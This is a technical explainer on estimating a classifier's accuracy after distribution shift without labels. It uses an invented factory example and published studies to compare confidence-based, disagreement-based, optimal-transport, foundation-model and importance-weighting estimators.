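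1. The accuracy of a classifier f is the average of Q(f(x)|x) over inputs drawn from Q(x). If the evidence determines Q(y|x), it also determines accuracy.
2. Suppose instead that two versions, Q₁(y|x) and Q₂(y|x), fit the evidence equally well but differ on some share of the inputs. Each version's probabilities add up to 1 for every input, so wherever the two differ, at least one class is more probable under Q₁.
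3. Consider the classifier that predicts, for each input, the class for which Q₁(y|x) − Q₂(y|x) is largest. That difference is never negative, and it is positive wherever the versions differ.
4. This classifier is therefore more accurate under Q₁ than under Q₂. An estimator receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two versions, so it doesn't show that every classifier's accuracy is uncertain. If a new definition made 4% of the factory's predictions wrong and another 4% right, accuracy would still be 90%, but nobody could tell from the factory's photographs that this had happened.

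Garg and colleagues also conclude that no single method works for every kind of shift, even if the shift must be either covariate shift or label shift. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler version of the factory example shows the same thing. In this version, every photograph looks either clean or flawed, and the classifier passes the clean-looking ones and rejects the flawed-looking ones. The share of flawed-looking photographs then rises from 18% to 37.5%. Under label shift, half of all parts are now defective, and accuracy is 82.5%. Under covariate shift, a passed part is still sound with probability 760/820 and a rejected part is still defective with probability 140/180, so accuracy is 0.625 × 0.927 + 0.375 × 0.778, or about 87.1%.

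Tasche analyses a more general family of shifts, which includes both covariate shift and label shift. A factory that assumed only that its shift belonged to this family still couldn't rule out either answer.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, find a similar limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. They construct two cases with the same labelled data from before the shift and the same unlabelled inputs after it. Any rule that is reliable for every class in both cases must return larger sets than necessary in one of them. Similarly, to be sure of never overstating the network's accuracy, the factory would have to report 82% even when the true figure was 90%.

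### Assumptions that restore an answer

The table compares four common assumptions that would let an estimator give a definite answer. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class.

| Assumption | What would break it | Could unlabelled production data reveal the break? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with reference data that cover the new inputs | Inputs of a new kind, or different labels for the same inputs | New kinds of input, often; different labels, no |
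| Label shift, with an invertible confusion matrix | A change in how a class looks, or a new class | Sometimes, if no mix of the old classes could produce the new inputs |
| Confidence that is still calibrated | More errors at the same confidence | Not reliably; checking calibration takes labels |
| Disagreement between models that matches their error | Models that make the same mistakes | No, because shared mistakes look like agreement |

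### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. A team can therefore measure these accuracies on reference data and average them, weighting each by that kind's share of production inputs. Reweighting a labelled test set uses the same idea. In the weakened lamp example, the weighted average is 82%, which is correct.

The reference data must include every kind of input in the production window. If 10% of the factory's photographs came from a new infrared camera and accuracy on the rest was 90%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) cites earlier work showing that covariate shift and a small measured difference between old and new inputs are not enough to determine the new labels. It also warns that training a network to represent old and new inputs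 alike can discard information without this showing in the training objective. A team that checked coverage only on such representations could miss a new kind of input.

A new camera would probably be noticeable in the photographs, but a change in P(y|x) would not. P(y|x) can change even if the definition of a defect stays the same. For example, if a new supplier's metal cracked more often beneath the surface, parts with the same appearance would be defective more often. Unlabelled inputs can never refute the assumption that P(y|x) has stayed fixed, because that assumption is compatible with any mix of inputs that the reference data cover.

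Label shift is easier to test. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. Months later, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the true rate and whether the classifier is still accurate. If X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do X-rays of patients without it, the classifier recognises each group at the same rate as before. The clinic can then use those rates to estimate the share of patients with pneumonia from the share of positive predictions.

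In the invented factory, the classifier rejects 5% of sound parts and 70% of defective ones. If π is the share of defective parts, the share rejected is r = 0.05(1 − π) + 0.70π, which gives π = (r − 0.05)/0.65. When r is 37.5%, π is 50% and accuracy is 82.5%. π can be calculated from r only because the two rejection rates differ. A classifier that rejected 30% of both sound and defective parts would reject 30% of all parts whatever the value of π. With more classes, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which the developers can check on labelled data before release. Every class that occurs in production must also occur in the reference data.

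If the lamp weakens instead, the factory still rejects 18% of parts, so this calculation gives 90%, although accuracy is 82%. The error can be detected from the share of dim photographs, which has risen to 50%. Dim photographs made up 10% of the test set for both sound and defective parts, so a change in the proportions of the two classes could not have caused that rise. A rejection rate well below 5% or above 70% would also rule out label shift. None of these checks detects the unannounced stricter definition, and the calculation again gives 90% when accuracy is 82%.

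Leest and colleagues observe that most research on estimating performance without labels has made strong assumptions about where the change comes from. They study changes in the population and faults in the data together.

### Calibrated confidence and disagreement

If a network is calibrated on the production inputs, its average confidence equals its accuracy there. But calibration depends on the data as well as the network, so it can fail when the inputs change, even if P(y|x) does not. Suppose the factory's network gave every photograph a confidence of 90%. It would be perfectly calibrated on the test set, where it is right 90% of the time. If half the photographs then became dim, its average confidence would still be 90%, but its accuracy would fall to 82%.

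*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that average confidence was a fairly accurate estimate of performance when the detector predicted the classes in roughly their true proportions. The error grew as the predicted and true proportions diverged. The paper's alternative estimator compares the network's output probabilities with the class proportions in the training data, so it assumes that those proportions stay the same in use. That assumption may be reasonable when only the background clutter changes, but not when targets become more common.

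Another approach is to train several networks and measure how often they disagree. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting values or the order of the examples. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks with different starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images.

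Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate on average if the ensemble, meaning the networks taken together, is calibrated. With two classes, if a share q of the networks predict the first class for an input, two randomly chosen networks disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of all such inputs belong to the first class. A random network is wrong on those with probability 1 − q and on the rest with probability q, so its error rate is also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

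The proof covers distribution shift, provided the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, error and disagreement roughly matched in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration would require labels, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

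Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but also includes images from ImageNet. Calibration was worse on the new data and got worse as disagreement increased, so the assumption is least reliable when monitoring matters most. Still, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement may be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't give an accurate estimate of the error.

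Disagreement between two classifiers puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, without any assumption about the shift. Whenever they disagree on a part, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of parts, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. Low disagreement doesn't show that accuracy is high, because both classifiers can make the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the factory's old labels, for example, could both accept every scratched part that the customer now considers defective.

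*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses disagreement between classifiers to set an upper limit on error. The method searches for a second classifier, the critic, whose disagreement with the model increases as much as possible between the reference data and the production inputs. It assumes that the model's disagreement with the true labels has increased no more than this. If the critic's disagreement rises by 6 points, a model with 10% error before the shift has at most 16% after it. The assumption seems plausible when the labelling rule is fixed, because the true labels, unlike the critic, weren't chosen to maximise disagreement with the model. After the unannounced change of definition, however, the photographs are the same as before, so the critic's disagreement doesn't rise and the limit stays at 10%, while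 the true error is 18%.

Even methods with formal guarantees depend on such assumptions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that, under certain conditions on the shift and the true labels, their disagreement monitor detects harmful shifts and ignores benign ones.

### Information from outside the input

A team can also look for evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as violations of a known rule of the domain. Suppose every part from a batch that fails a hardness test is defective. Each such part that the classifier passes is then a known error, and if these errors make up 3% of production, accuracy is at most 97%. In the digit experiment described earlier, a rule about which digits could appear on which form exposed a label swap that was not apparent from the network's outputs.

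The overall defect rate can also help, even without labels for individual parts. Zang and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate is at least as large as the mismatch between the predicted and true class proportions. If the factory learned that the customer now considers 28% of parts defective while the classifier still rejects 18%, it would know that at least 10% of predictions were wrong. The actual error rate is higher, at 18%, because wrongly rejected parts offset some of the missed defects in the totals.

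A second sensor is useful only if the factory knows something about how its readings relate to the correct label. Otherwise the readings become part of a larger input, and the same proof applies. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows that three views of each input can be enough to estimate a model's error without labels, if the views are independent of one another given the label.

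Suppose three instruments classify parts as sound or defective. Each is equally accurate on both classes, and their mistakes are independent. The first two agree on 74% of parts, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If two instruments have accuracies a and b, their agreement rate g satisfies 2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Combining the equations for the three pairs gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64 for the first instrument, so its accuracy is either 90% or 10%. Both are possible because swapping "sound" and "defective" throughout would leave the agreement rates unchanged. Steinhardt and Liang's method has the same ambiguity and resolves it by choosing the most favourable assignment of classes.

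This calculation would be invalid if a fault made two of the instruments fail together. It would also be invalid if the definition changed to one that none of the instruments measures, because their agreement would still reflect the old definition.

Later outcomes, such as returns, can directly reveal a new definition of a defect. If the customer returned every defective part it received, the unannounced change would raise returns from 60 to 140 for every 1,000 parts made. This rise would distinguish 82% accuracy from 90%, which the photographs could not do, but only after the parts had reached the customer. Returns also cannot show how many sound parts the classifier rejected, because those parts never leave the factory.

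## Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence and agreement

To build an accuracy estimator, a team uses its reference data to learn how a quantity computed from a network's outputs relates to the network's accuracy. The quantity may be the network's confidence, its agreement with another network, or the mix of classes it predicts. The team then computes the same quantity on a production window and converts it into an accuracy estimate. The estimate is right only if the relationship still holds after the shift, which the team can't confirm from unlabelled data.

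### Average confidence and three ways to correct it

The simplest estimator is average confidence. If qᵢ is the network's confidence in its prediction for input i, the estimated accuracy on a window of n inputs is (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n. The estimate is good if the network is calibrated on those inputs and too high if the network is overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested this estimator on a network that sorts small images into ten classes, using 95 sets of artificially corrupted images. The estimates differed from true accuracy by an average of 32.6 percentage points.

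Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T before the softmax, so the confidence becomes the largest value of exp(z_k/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all classes j. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. For example, with scores of 2.2 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. The predicted class stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the scores. To estimate accuracy, a team chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the reference data, then uses the same T in production.

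Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects the average directly:

estimated accuracy = A_ref − (C_ref − C_window),

where A_ref is accuracy on the reference data, and C_ref and C_window are the average confidence on the reference data and in the window. Suppose an overconfident version of the invented factory's network had an average confidence of 94% on reference data, where its accuracy was 90%. If its average confidence fell to 88% in production, DoC would estimate 90 − (94 − 88) = 84%.

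Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of production inputs with confidence above a threshold t, rather than as the average confidence. The team chooses t so that the share of reference inputs with confidence above it equals the accuracy on the reference data. Garg and colleagues proposed ATC in the same paper in which they proved that no estimator works for every shift. ATC can still work when a network's confidence is too high throughout, because the threshold rises with the confidence.

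On the corrupted images, the mean error fell to 6.5 points with temperature scaling, 11.7 with DoC and 4.1 with ATC. DoC probably did worst because it subtracts the same amount no matter how overconfident the network becomes.

### One set of invented scores, with a success and a failure

Suppose the invented factory's network produces only three levels of confidence. The table shows how many parts are at each level, with the number classified correctly in brackets. In one production window, vibration has blurred many of the photographs. In another, a new coating makes cracks look like clean metal.

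| Invented factory | Reference data | Blurred photographs | New coating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 | 800 (760) | 400 (380) | 850 (710) |
| Confidence 0.80 | 100 (80) | 400 (320) | 100 (80) |
| Confidence 0.60 | 100 (60) | 200 (120) | 50 (30) |
| True accuracy | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| ATC estimate | 90% | 80% | 95% |

A threshold of 0.70 suits ATC here because 900 of the 1,000 reference parts have a higher confidence, and the model is right on 900 parts. ATC in effect counts every part above the threshold as correct and every part below it as wrong. On the reference data, the model is wrong on 60 parts above the threshold and right on 60 below it, so ATC's mistakes cancel out.

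The blurred photographs lower the network's confidence, but it is still calibrated: 95% of its predictions at 0.95 confidence are correct, as are 80% at 0.80 and 60% at 0.60. Its average confidence is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 82%, which equals its true accuracy. ATC gives 80%, because it now counts 100 wrong predictions above the threshold as right and 120 right predictions below it as wrong, so these errors no longer fully cancel.

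With the new coating, the network passes cracked parts with a confidence of 0.95, and only 710 of its 850 most confident predictions are correct. Both estimates rise above 90% even though accuracy has fallen by 8 points. Temperature scaling and DoC would make no correction, because average confidence already equalled accuracy on the reference data.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

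If two separately trained networks disagree on a share D of the inputs in a production window, the estimated accuracy is 1 − D. With more than two networks, the team averages D over all pairs. Jiang and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data.

With two classes, exactly one of two networks is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of the inputs and are both wrong on a further share S, their error rates add up to D + 2S, so their average error rate is D/2 + S. The method works when this average equals D, which happens exactly when S = D/2, meaning that shared mistakes are half as common as disagreements.

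Suppose two networks in the invented factory disagree on 18% of parts and are both wrong on 9%. Their average error rate is 9% plus half of 18%, or 18%, so the estimated accuracy of 82% is correct. If the new coating instead led both networks to pass the same cracked parts, they might disagree on 10% and both be wrong on 13%. Their average error rate would still be 18%, but the estimated accuracy would be 90%.

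Such shared mistakes are likely. Zang and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same training data, architecture and training procedure may make correlated errors when conditions change. A team could make the second network less similar to the first, but the method would underestimate accuracy if shared mistakes then became less than half as common as disagreements.

### Matching outputs to the expected class proportions

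Confidence optimal transport (COT) also uses the proportions of the classes in the reference data. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. For a window of n inputs, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network on the inputs and keep its probability for every class.
2. Write out n labels in the reference proportions. For the factory, 20% of them are "defective".
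3. Assign one label to each input. Assigning class k to input i costs 1 − p_ik, where p_ik is the network's probability of class k for that input.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost per input is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the invented network passes ten parts, each with a confidence of 0.95. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 95%. COT has to assign "defective" to two of the parts, which adds 0.95 each to the estimated number of errors, and "sound" to the other eight, which adds 0.05 each. The total is 2.3 errors in ten parts, so the estimated accuracy is 77%. If two of the ten parts really are defective, true accuracy is 80% and COT is much closer. But if the factory has stopped producing defects, true accuracy is 100% and COT is wrong by 23 percentage points.

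The thresholded version, COTT, counts costs the way ATC counts confidences. The team chooses a threshold so that, on reference data, the share of inputs whose assigned cost is at or above it equals the error rate. The estimated error rate in production is the share of costs at or above that threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 gives an error rate of 20%. COTT is less sensitive than COT to a few extreme costs, because a cost just above the threshold counts the same as a cost near 1.

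Zang and colleagues apply these calculations to radar, under the name probabilistic optimal transport, and prove that COT's accuracy estimate is never higher than average confidence. This is because average confidence corresponds to assigning each input its most probable class, which gives the lowest possible estimated error. They also prove that if the true class proportions have stayed the same, COT's estimated error rate is at least half the mismatch between predicted and true proportions. In the ten-part example the mismatch is 20 points, so COT could not have estimated an error rate below 10%.

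COT gives the same estimate as average confidence when the network already predicts the classes in the reference proportions, because the optimal assignment then gives every input its most probable class. Neither method therefore detects confident mistakes that cancel out in the class totals.

### Separate corrections for rare and common classes

A single temperature or threshold can estimate overall accuracy correctly while its estimates for every class are wrong. Li and colleagues explain that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single correction makes these errors cancel on the reference data, but they no longer cancel when the mix of predictions changes.

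In the invented factory's test, the network was right on 92.7% of the 820 parts it called sound and 77.8% of the 180 it called defective. Suppose its average confidence was 95% on the parts it called sound and 67% on those it called defective. Its average confidence over all parts is then 90%, the same as its accuracy, so a global method has nothing to correct. Now suppose the share of parts called defective rises to 37.5% while accuracy and average confidence within each group stay the same. True accuracy is then 87.1%, but average confidence is 84.5%.

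Class-wise calibration fits a separate correction for each predicted class. With temperature scaling, the team chooses T_j so that average confidence on the reference inputs assigned to class j equals the network's accuracy on them. Class-wise ATC uses a separate threshold for each predicted class. In the example, either method gives an estimated accuracy of 87.1%.

Class-wise calibration assumes that a "defective" prediction is as reliable as before. If the extra rejections came from label shift instead, true accuracy would be 82.5%, and the class-wise estimate would be further off than the global one. Li and colleagues report that class-wise calibration did reduce the error when all test images came from the two rarest of ten classes, but only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

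Their software tool, MOVAL, combines class-wise calibration with an ensemble of estimators. Besides the highest probability, it can use three other confidence scores:

- Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over all the classes.
- Doctor is based on the sum of the squared class probabilities.
- Energy is based on the size of the raw scores, which the softmax discards.

MOVAL calibrates several estimators separately and averages their results, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging helps only if the estimators differ. In a two-class problem such as the factory's, entropy and the highest probability rank inputs in the same order, so ATC gives the same estimate with either. In Zang and colleagues' two-class radar tests, the two versions of ATC had the same error.

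Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks. On the three classification tasks, class-wise calibration reduced ATC's mean error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. The error fell more when they applied temperature scaling before ATC, from 4.45 to 2.93. With temperature scaling alone, it fell only from 7.33 to 7.06. The ensemble's mean error was 3.09 points, versus 4.86 for the best existing method.

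Estimates for individual classes were much less accurate. The ensemble's mean error was 15.84 points for sensitivity (the share of a class that the network finds) and 24.10 points for precision (the share of its predictions of a class that are correct). A factory that wanted to know how many defects it was missing could not rely on the 3-point figure.

The other three tasks involved outlining organs or lesions in medical scans. MOVAL's estimates of the overlap between predicted and true outlines in three-dimensional scans were off by 7.74 points on average. For brain lesions, the error was 2.1 points on scans that software had altered, but 25.5 points on real scans from 12 other scanners. The best existing method was off by 40.5 points on the real scans, so MOVAL was an improvement but still not accurate enough to be useful. One of the single estimators did better than the ensemble on those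 scans, with an error of 16.8 points, but a hospital without labels could not have known which one to choose.

The main comparisons use 449 shifted datasets, of which only 28 came from other institutions or scanners. The team also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and metric. If they used the test results to choose, a new user should expect somewhat larger errors.

### Ranking many networks

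ODP-Bench, the collection of 29 shifted datasets mentioned earlier, also compares ten estimation methods on 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset and method, Yu and colleagues rank the networks once by the method's score and once by true accuracy, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

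ATC's rank correlation was 0.951 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.052 on a subgroup of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. It exceeded 0.7, the level Yu and colleagues consider effective, on 19 of the 29 datasets. On three datasets, no method was effective. Results were best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most.

The CheXpert subgroup consists of women who are ill. Yu and colleagues chose it and subgroups of two other datasets because networks tend to do worst on them. The training data in each dataset contain a spurious correlation that a network can learn as a shortcut. In the portrait dataset described earlier, for example, a network that infers hair colour from sex classifies blond men as not blond with high confidence. A network that relies more on this shortcut can be more confident but less accurate on blond men, so confidence no longer shows which network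 is better.

All the images in such a subgroup share one true label, which might also explain the failure. To check, Yu and colleagues tested ATC on single classes from a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the classes had no strong spurious correlation. Its rank correlation was between 0.737 and 0.878, so having only one class isn't enough to make ATC fail. Because the check used different images and networks, it is indirect evidence for the role of spurious correlations.

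The single class is probably a large part of the problem for COT and COTT. COTT's rank correlation on the CheXpert subgroup was −0.853. A perfect network would predict "ill" for every woman in the subgroup, but COTT would then have to assign many of them the label "healthy" at a high transport cost, so better networks would receive lower accuracy estimates.

The agreement method in ODP-Bench compares many networks at once. It relies on an observed pattern: networks' accuracies before and after a shift lie close to a line, and the agreement rates between pairs of networks lie close to the same line. The team can therefore find the line without new labels. The method reached a correlation of 0.979 on a set of cell images where the networks were badly calibrated, so agreement can rank networks well even where the calibration condition fails. But on the CheXpert subgroup, its correlation was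 −0.530.

### Tracking one network over time

A factory that monitors one network needs an estimate close to that network's true accuracy, which a high rank correlation across networks doesn't guarantee. Suppose three networks have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and an estimator gives 91%, 93% and 95%. Its rank correlation is 1, but it overstates the first network's accuracy by 21 points.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studies both ranking different networks and tracking a single network's accuracy. When ATC was used to rank many networks on six ImageNet variants, its average rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.942. For single networks tested on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a straight-line fit between ATC and true accuracy had an R² of 0.977 for a vision transformer but only 0.409 for ConvNeXt. ATC can therefore work well for choosing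 a network but poorly for monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

The nuclear norm was the most consistent score in their tests, with an average R² of 0.984, against 0.891 for ATC. To compute it, a team puts the network's class probabilities in a table with one row per input and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in independent directions. After scaling, the score is highest when the network is confident and spreads its predictions evenly over the classes. To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, a team has to fit a line on shifted data with known accuracy.

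Unbalanced classes can make this score misleading. If the invented factory's network gave every prediction 100% confidence and classified 18% of parts as defective, the scaled score would be 0.94. If label shift raised that share to 37.5%, the score would rise to 0.99, even though accuracy would fall from 90% to 82.5%. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC were less affected.

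Even a high R² doesn't show how many percentage points an estimate will be off. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this error for 18 image test settings, averaged over networks at different stages of training. The table also includes MOVAL's results for skin images from seven other institutions and Zang and colleagues' results for radar. All figures are average errors in percentage points, and a dash means the study didn't report that method for that test.

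| Estimator | 18 image settings | Skin images | Radar, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 20.8 | 32.17 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 11.0 | – |
| DoC | 12.70 | 15.3 | 31.45 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 8.3 | 27.09 |
| Agreement of two networks | 14.87 | – | – |
| COT | 7.65 | – | 3.76 |
| COTT | 6.72 | – | 2.17 |
| MOVAL ensemble | – | 3.9 | – |

Even the better average errors across the 18 image settings exceed the 5-point tolerance used for the invented factory. The best method also varied by setting. COTT had the smallest error in six settings, but on handwritten digits it was off by 13.81 points, while average confidence was off by only 1.97.

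Results for the same method and the same kind of shift can differ greatly between studies. ATC had ranked networks almost perfectly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in ODP-Bench. On the same kind of images, its mean error was 14.11 points in this comparison and 4.1 points in MOVAL's tests. The studies used different networks and trained them differently, so another team can't reliably predict the method's error on its own network from a published figure.

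The radar study comes closest to monitoring a fixed system. A coastal radar recorded echoes from ships, buoys and the sea for about a minute every hour over nearly three days, producing 71 recordings. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each detector on the other 70. Because most recordings caused few errors, the team grouped them by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. Average confidence and ATC did worst on the recordings where the detectors made the most errors, which matter most for monitoring.

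COTT's error was low, at 2.17 points, and rose only to 6.20 points when the detectors had to distinguish five classes. But this accuracy depends on stable class proportions.

### A foundation model as a second opinion

A network's own outputs can't reveal a mistake that it makes confidently, but a model with different training may not make the same mistake. Li and colleagues propose a method called FRAP, which obtains a second opinion from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They use CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description of each class. FRAP works as follows:

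1. Convert the foundation model's scores into probabilities, choosing a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the network's probabilities on the production images.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. For each class, multiply the network's probability by the averaged probability, and add up the products to get a score for the image.
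4. Find a threshold on reference data, as in ATC, and count the production images whose scores fall below it as errors.

Suppose the factory's network gives a part a 95% probability of being sound. If CLIP gives 80%, the score is 0.84. If CLIP gives only 20%, the score falls to 0.60, even though the network's confidence is the same. FRAP could then detect some of the cracks under the new coating, if CLIP recognised them.

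FRAP's mean error over the 18 settings was 6.53 points with CLIP, slightly better than COTT's 6.72, and 7.32 with SigLIP. On a natural variant of CIFAR-10, FRAP's error was only 2.14 points, compared with 12.00 for ATC, but on handwritten digits FRAP's error was 12.42.

Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32 points, so combining the models is clearly better than relying on CLIP alone. When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the error was still only 8.10 points, slightly less than ATC's 8.45. Much of FRAP's performance therefore comes from the network's own outputs and the threshold. Using CLIP instead of random probabilities reduces the error by about 1.6 points on average. The benefit may be even smaller for specialised images, such as photographs of metal parts, that are rare in a general model's training data.

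### Choosing an estimator and testing it on past shifts

The choice of estimator depends mainly on what the team expects to stay the same. COTT is a good candidate if class proportions are stable and the inputs change in appearance, so it is a poor choice for the factory if the defect rate changes from week to week. ATC takes little computation and is often better than average confidence. Class-wise versions are worth trying when classes are unbalanced and there are enough labels. Li and colleagues found that about 60 reference examples per class gave stable results with MOVAL, and they suggest sharing corrections among similar classes when some are too rare. If the network is likely to have learned a shortcut, none of these estimators is safe to use by itself.

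A team can run several estimators at once, since most need only the network's outputs. Li and colleagues recommend labelling some inputs or reviewing them by hand if the estimates diverge, or if the estimated class proportions move far from those in the reference data. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because estimators can err in the same direction. Average confidence and ATC both overestimated accuracy on the factory's new coating.

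Before relying on an estimator, the team should back-test it, which means applying it to past periods whose labels are now available. The radar study is a useful model, except that some of its test recordings are older than the one used for training. A back-test for monitoring should move forward in time:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Fix the network, temperatures and thresholds using only data from before it.
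2. Divide the later labelled data into windows of the size that the monitor will use, and estimate accuracy in each without using the labels.
3. Compare each estimate with the window's true accuracy, and record whether it was too high or too low.
4. Examine the windows with low accuracy separately, and count how many harmful shifts the estimates would have missed.

The last step matters because past windows are usually normal. Suppose the invented factory has ten past windows, nine with 90% accuracy and one with 70%. An estimator that always returned 90% would have a mean error of only 2 points. Giving the normal and bad windows equal weight, as in the radar study, raises the mean error to 10 points.

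Each window also needs enough labels. With 200 labelled parts and an accuracy near 85%, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way, so an apparent error of that size may not come from the estimator. If the team compares several estimators, it should choose one using some of the past shifts and measure its error on others. Otherwise the chosen estimator's error will look too small, for the same reason that the best of 20 test scores is too high.

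If few real shifts are available, the team can create artificial ones by dimming or blurring old photographs. MOVAL's brain-lesion results show the risk of relying on these alone. A hospital that had tested only altered scans would have expected an error of about 2 points on the other scanners, but the actual error was 25. Even a few datasets from another production line, camera or season are better evidence.

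The team should also use the back-test to interpret later estimates. Suppose the factory's estimator was up to 6 points too high on past shifts. If it now estimates 88%, the true accuracy could be 82%, which is below the factory's 85% minimum. The factory would have to label some parts to check whether accuracy has fallen below that minimum.

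## Estimating accuracy by reweighting the labelled test set

Importance weighting estimates operational accuracy from labelled reference data instead of the network's confidence. A team scores the reference data again, but counts each item according to how much more common its kind is in production. If p(x) is the density of input x in the reference data and q(x) its density in production, the item's weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With cᵢ equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate from n reference items is

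estimated accuracy = (w(x₁)c₁ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ)/n.

The estimate assumes covariate shift.

When the lamp weakens in the invented factory, dim photographs go from 10% to 50% of all photographs, so each dim test photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The share of other photographs falls from 90% to 50%, so each of those in the test set gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The classifier was right on 72 of the 100 dim test photographs and 828 of the other 900. The weighted number of correct predictions is 72 × 5 + 828 × 0.556 = 820 out of 1,000, which gives the true accuracy of 82%.

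The same weights can be used for other measures. Of the 60 defective parts the classifier missed in the test, 15 were in dim photographs. After reweighting, these 60 count as 15 × 5 + 45 × 0.556 = 100 missed parts, so about 12% of the parts the classifier passes are defective, up from 7%.

### Finding the weights for complex inputs

The factory can't count how often each possible arrangement of pixels occurs, as it can with dim photographs. A common solution is to train a second network, called a domain classifier, to tell reference inputs from production inputs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability d of coming from production, the input's weight is d/(1 − d). If the numbers were unequal, the team multiplies this by the number of reference inputs divided by the number of production inputs.

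Suppose the factory trains a domain classifier on 1,000 photographs from each source. Of these 2,000 photographs, 600 are dim, and 500 of the dim ones come from production, so an ideal domain classifier gives each dim photograph d = 5/6 and a weight of 5. Of the other 1,400, 500 come from production, so each gets a weight of 500/900 = 0.556. The team should compute the weights on photographs the domain classifier has not trained on, because it could memorise which of its training photographs were reference data and give them all weights near zero.

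A domain classifier also detects changes that don't affect accuracy. If the factory's cameras started saving files in a slightly different format, the domain classifier might recognise every production photograph by its format. All the reference photographs would then get weights near zero, even if the inspection network were unaffected. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by weighting only on properties that a person expects to matter, called slices. A slice can be as simple as "blurry" or "contains the word *not*".

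They tested the idea on networks that classify faces as male or female, after raising the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30%. One network was 97.5% accurate on sharp photographs and 91% accurate on blurry ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. Weighting on the blurry label alone estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for a domain classifier and 1.74 for the unweighted test figure. On a set of online comments, where the shift was in how often comments mentioned groups such as women, the domain classifier did better, with an error of 0.03 points compared with 0.12 for slices.

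Reweighting works badly if the slices miss an important difference between the test set and the data in use. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues estimated accuracy for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their estimates were off by an average of 16.9 percentage points with one slice and 5.9 with four. Adding the output of a domain classifier as a further slice reduced the error to 0.6.

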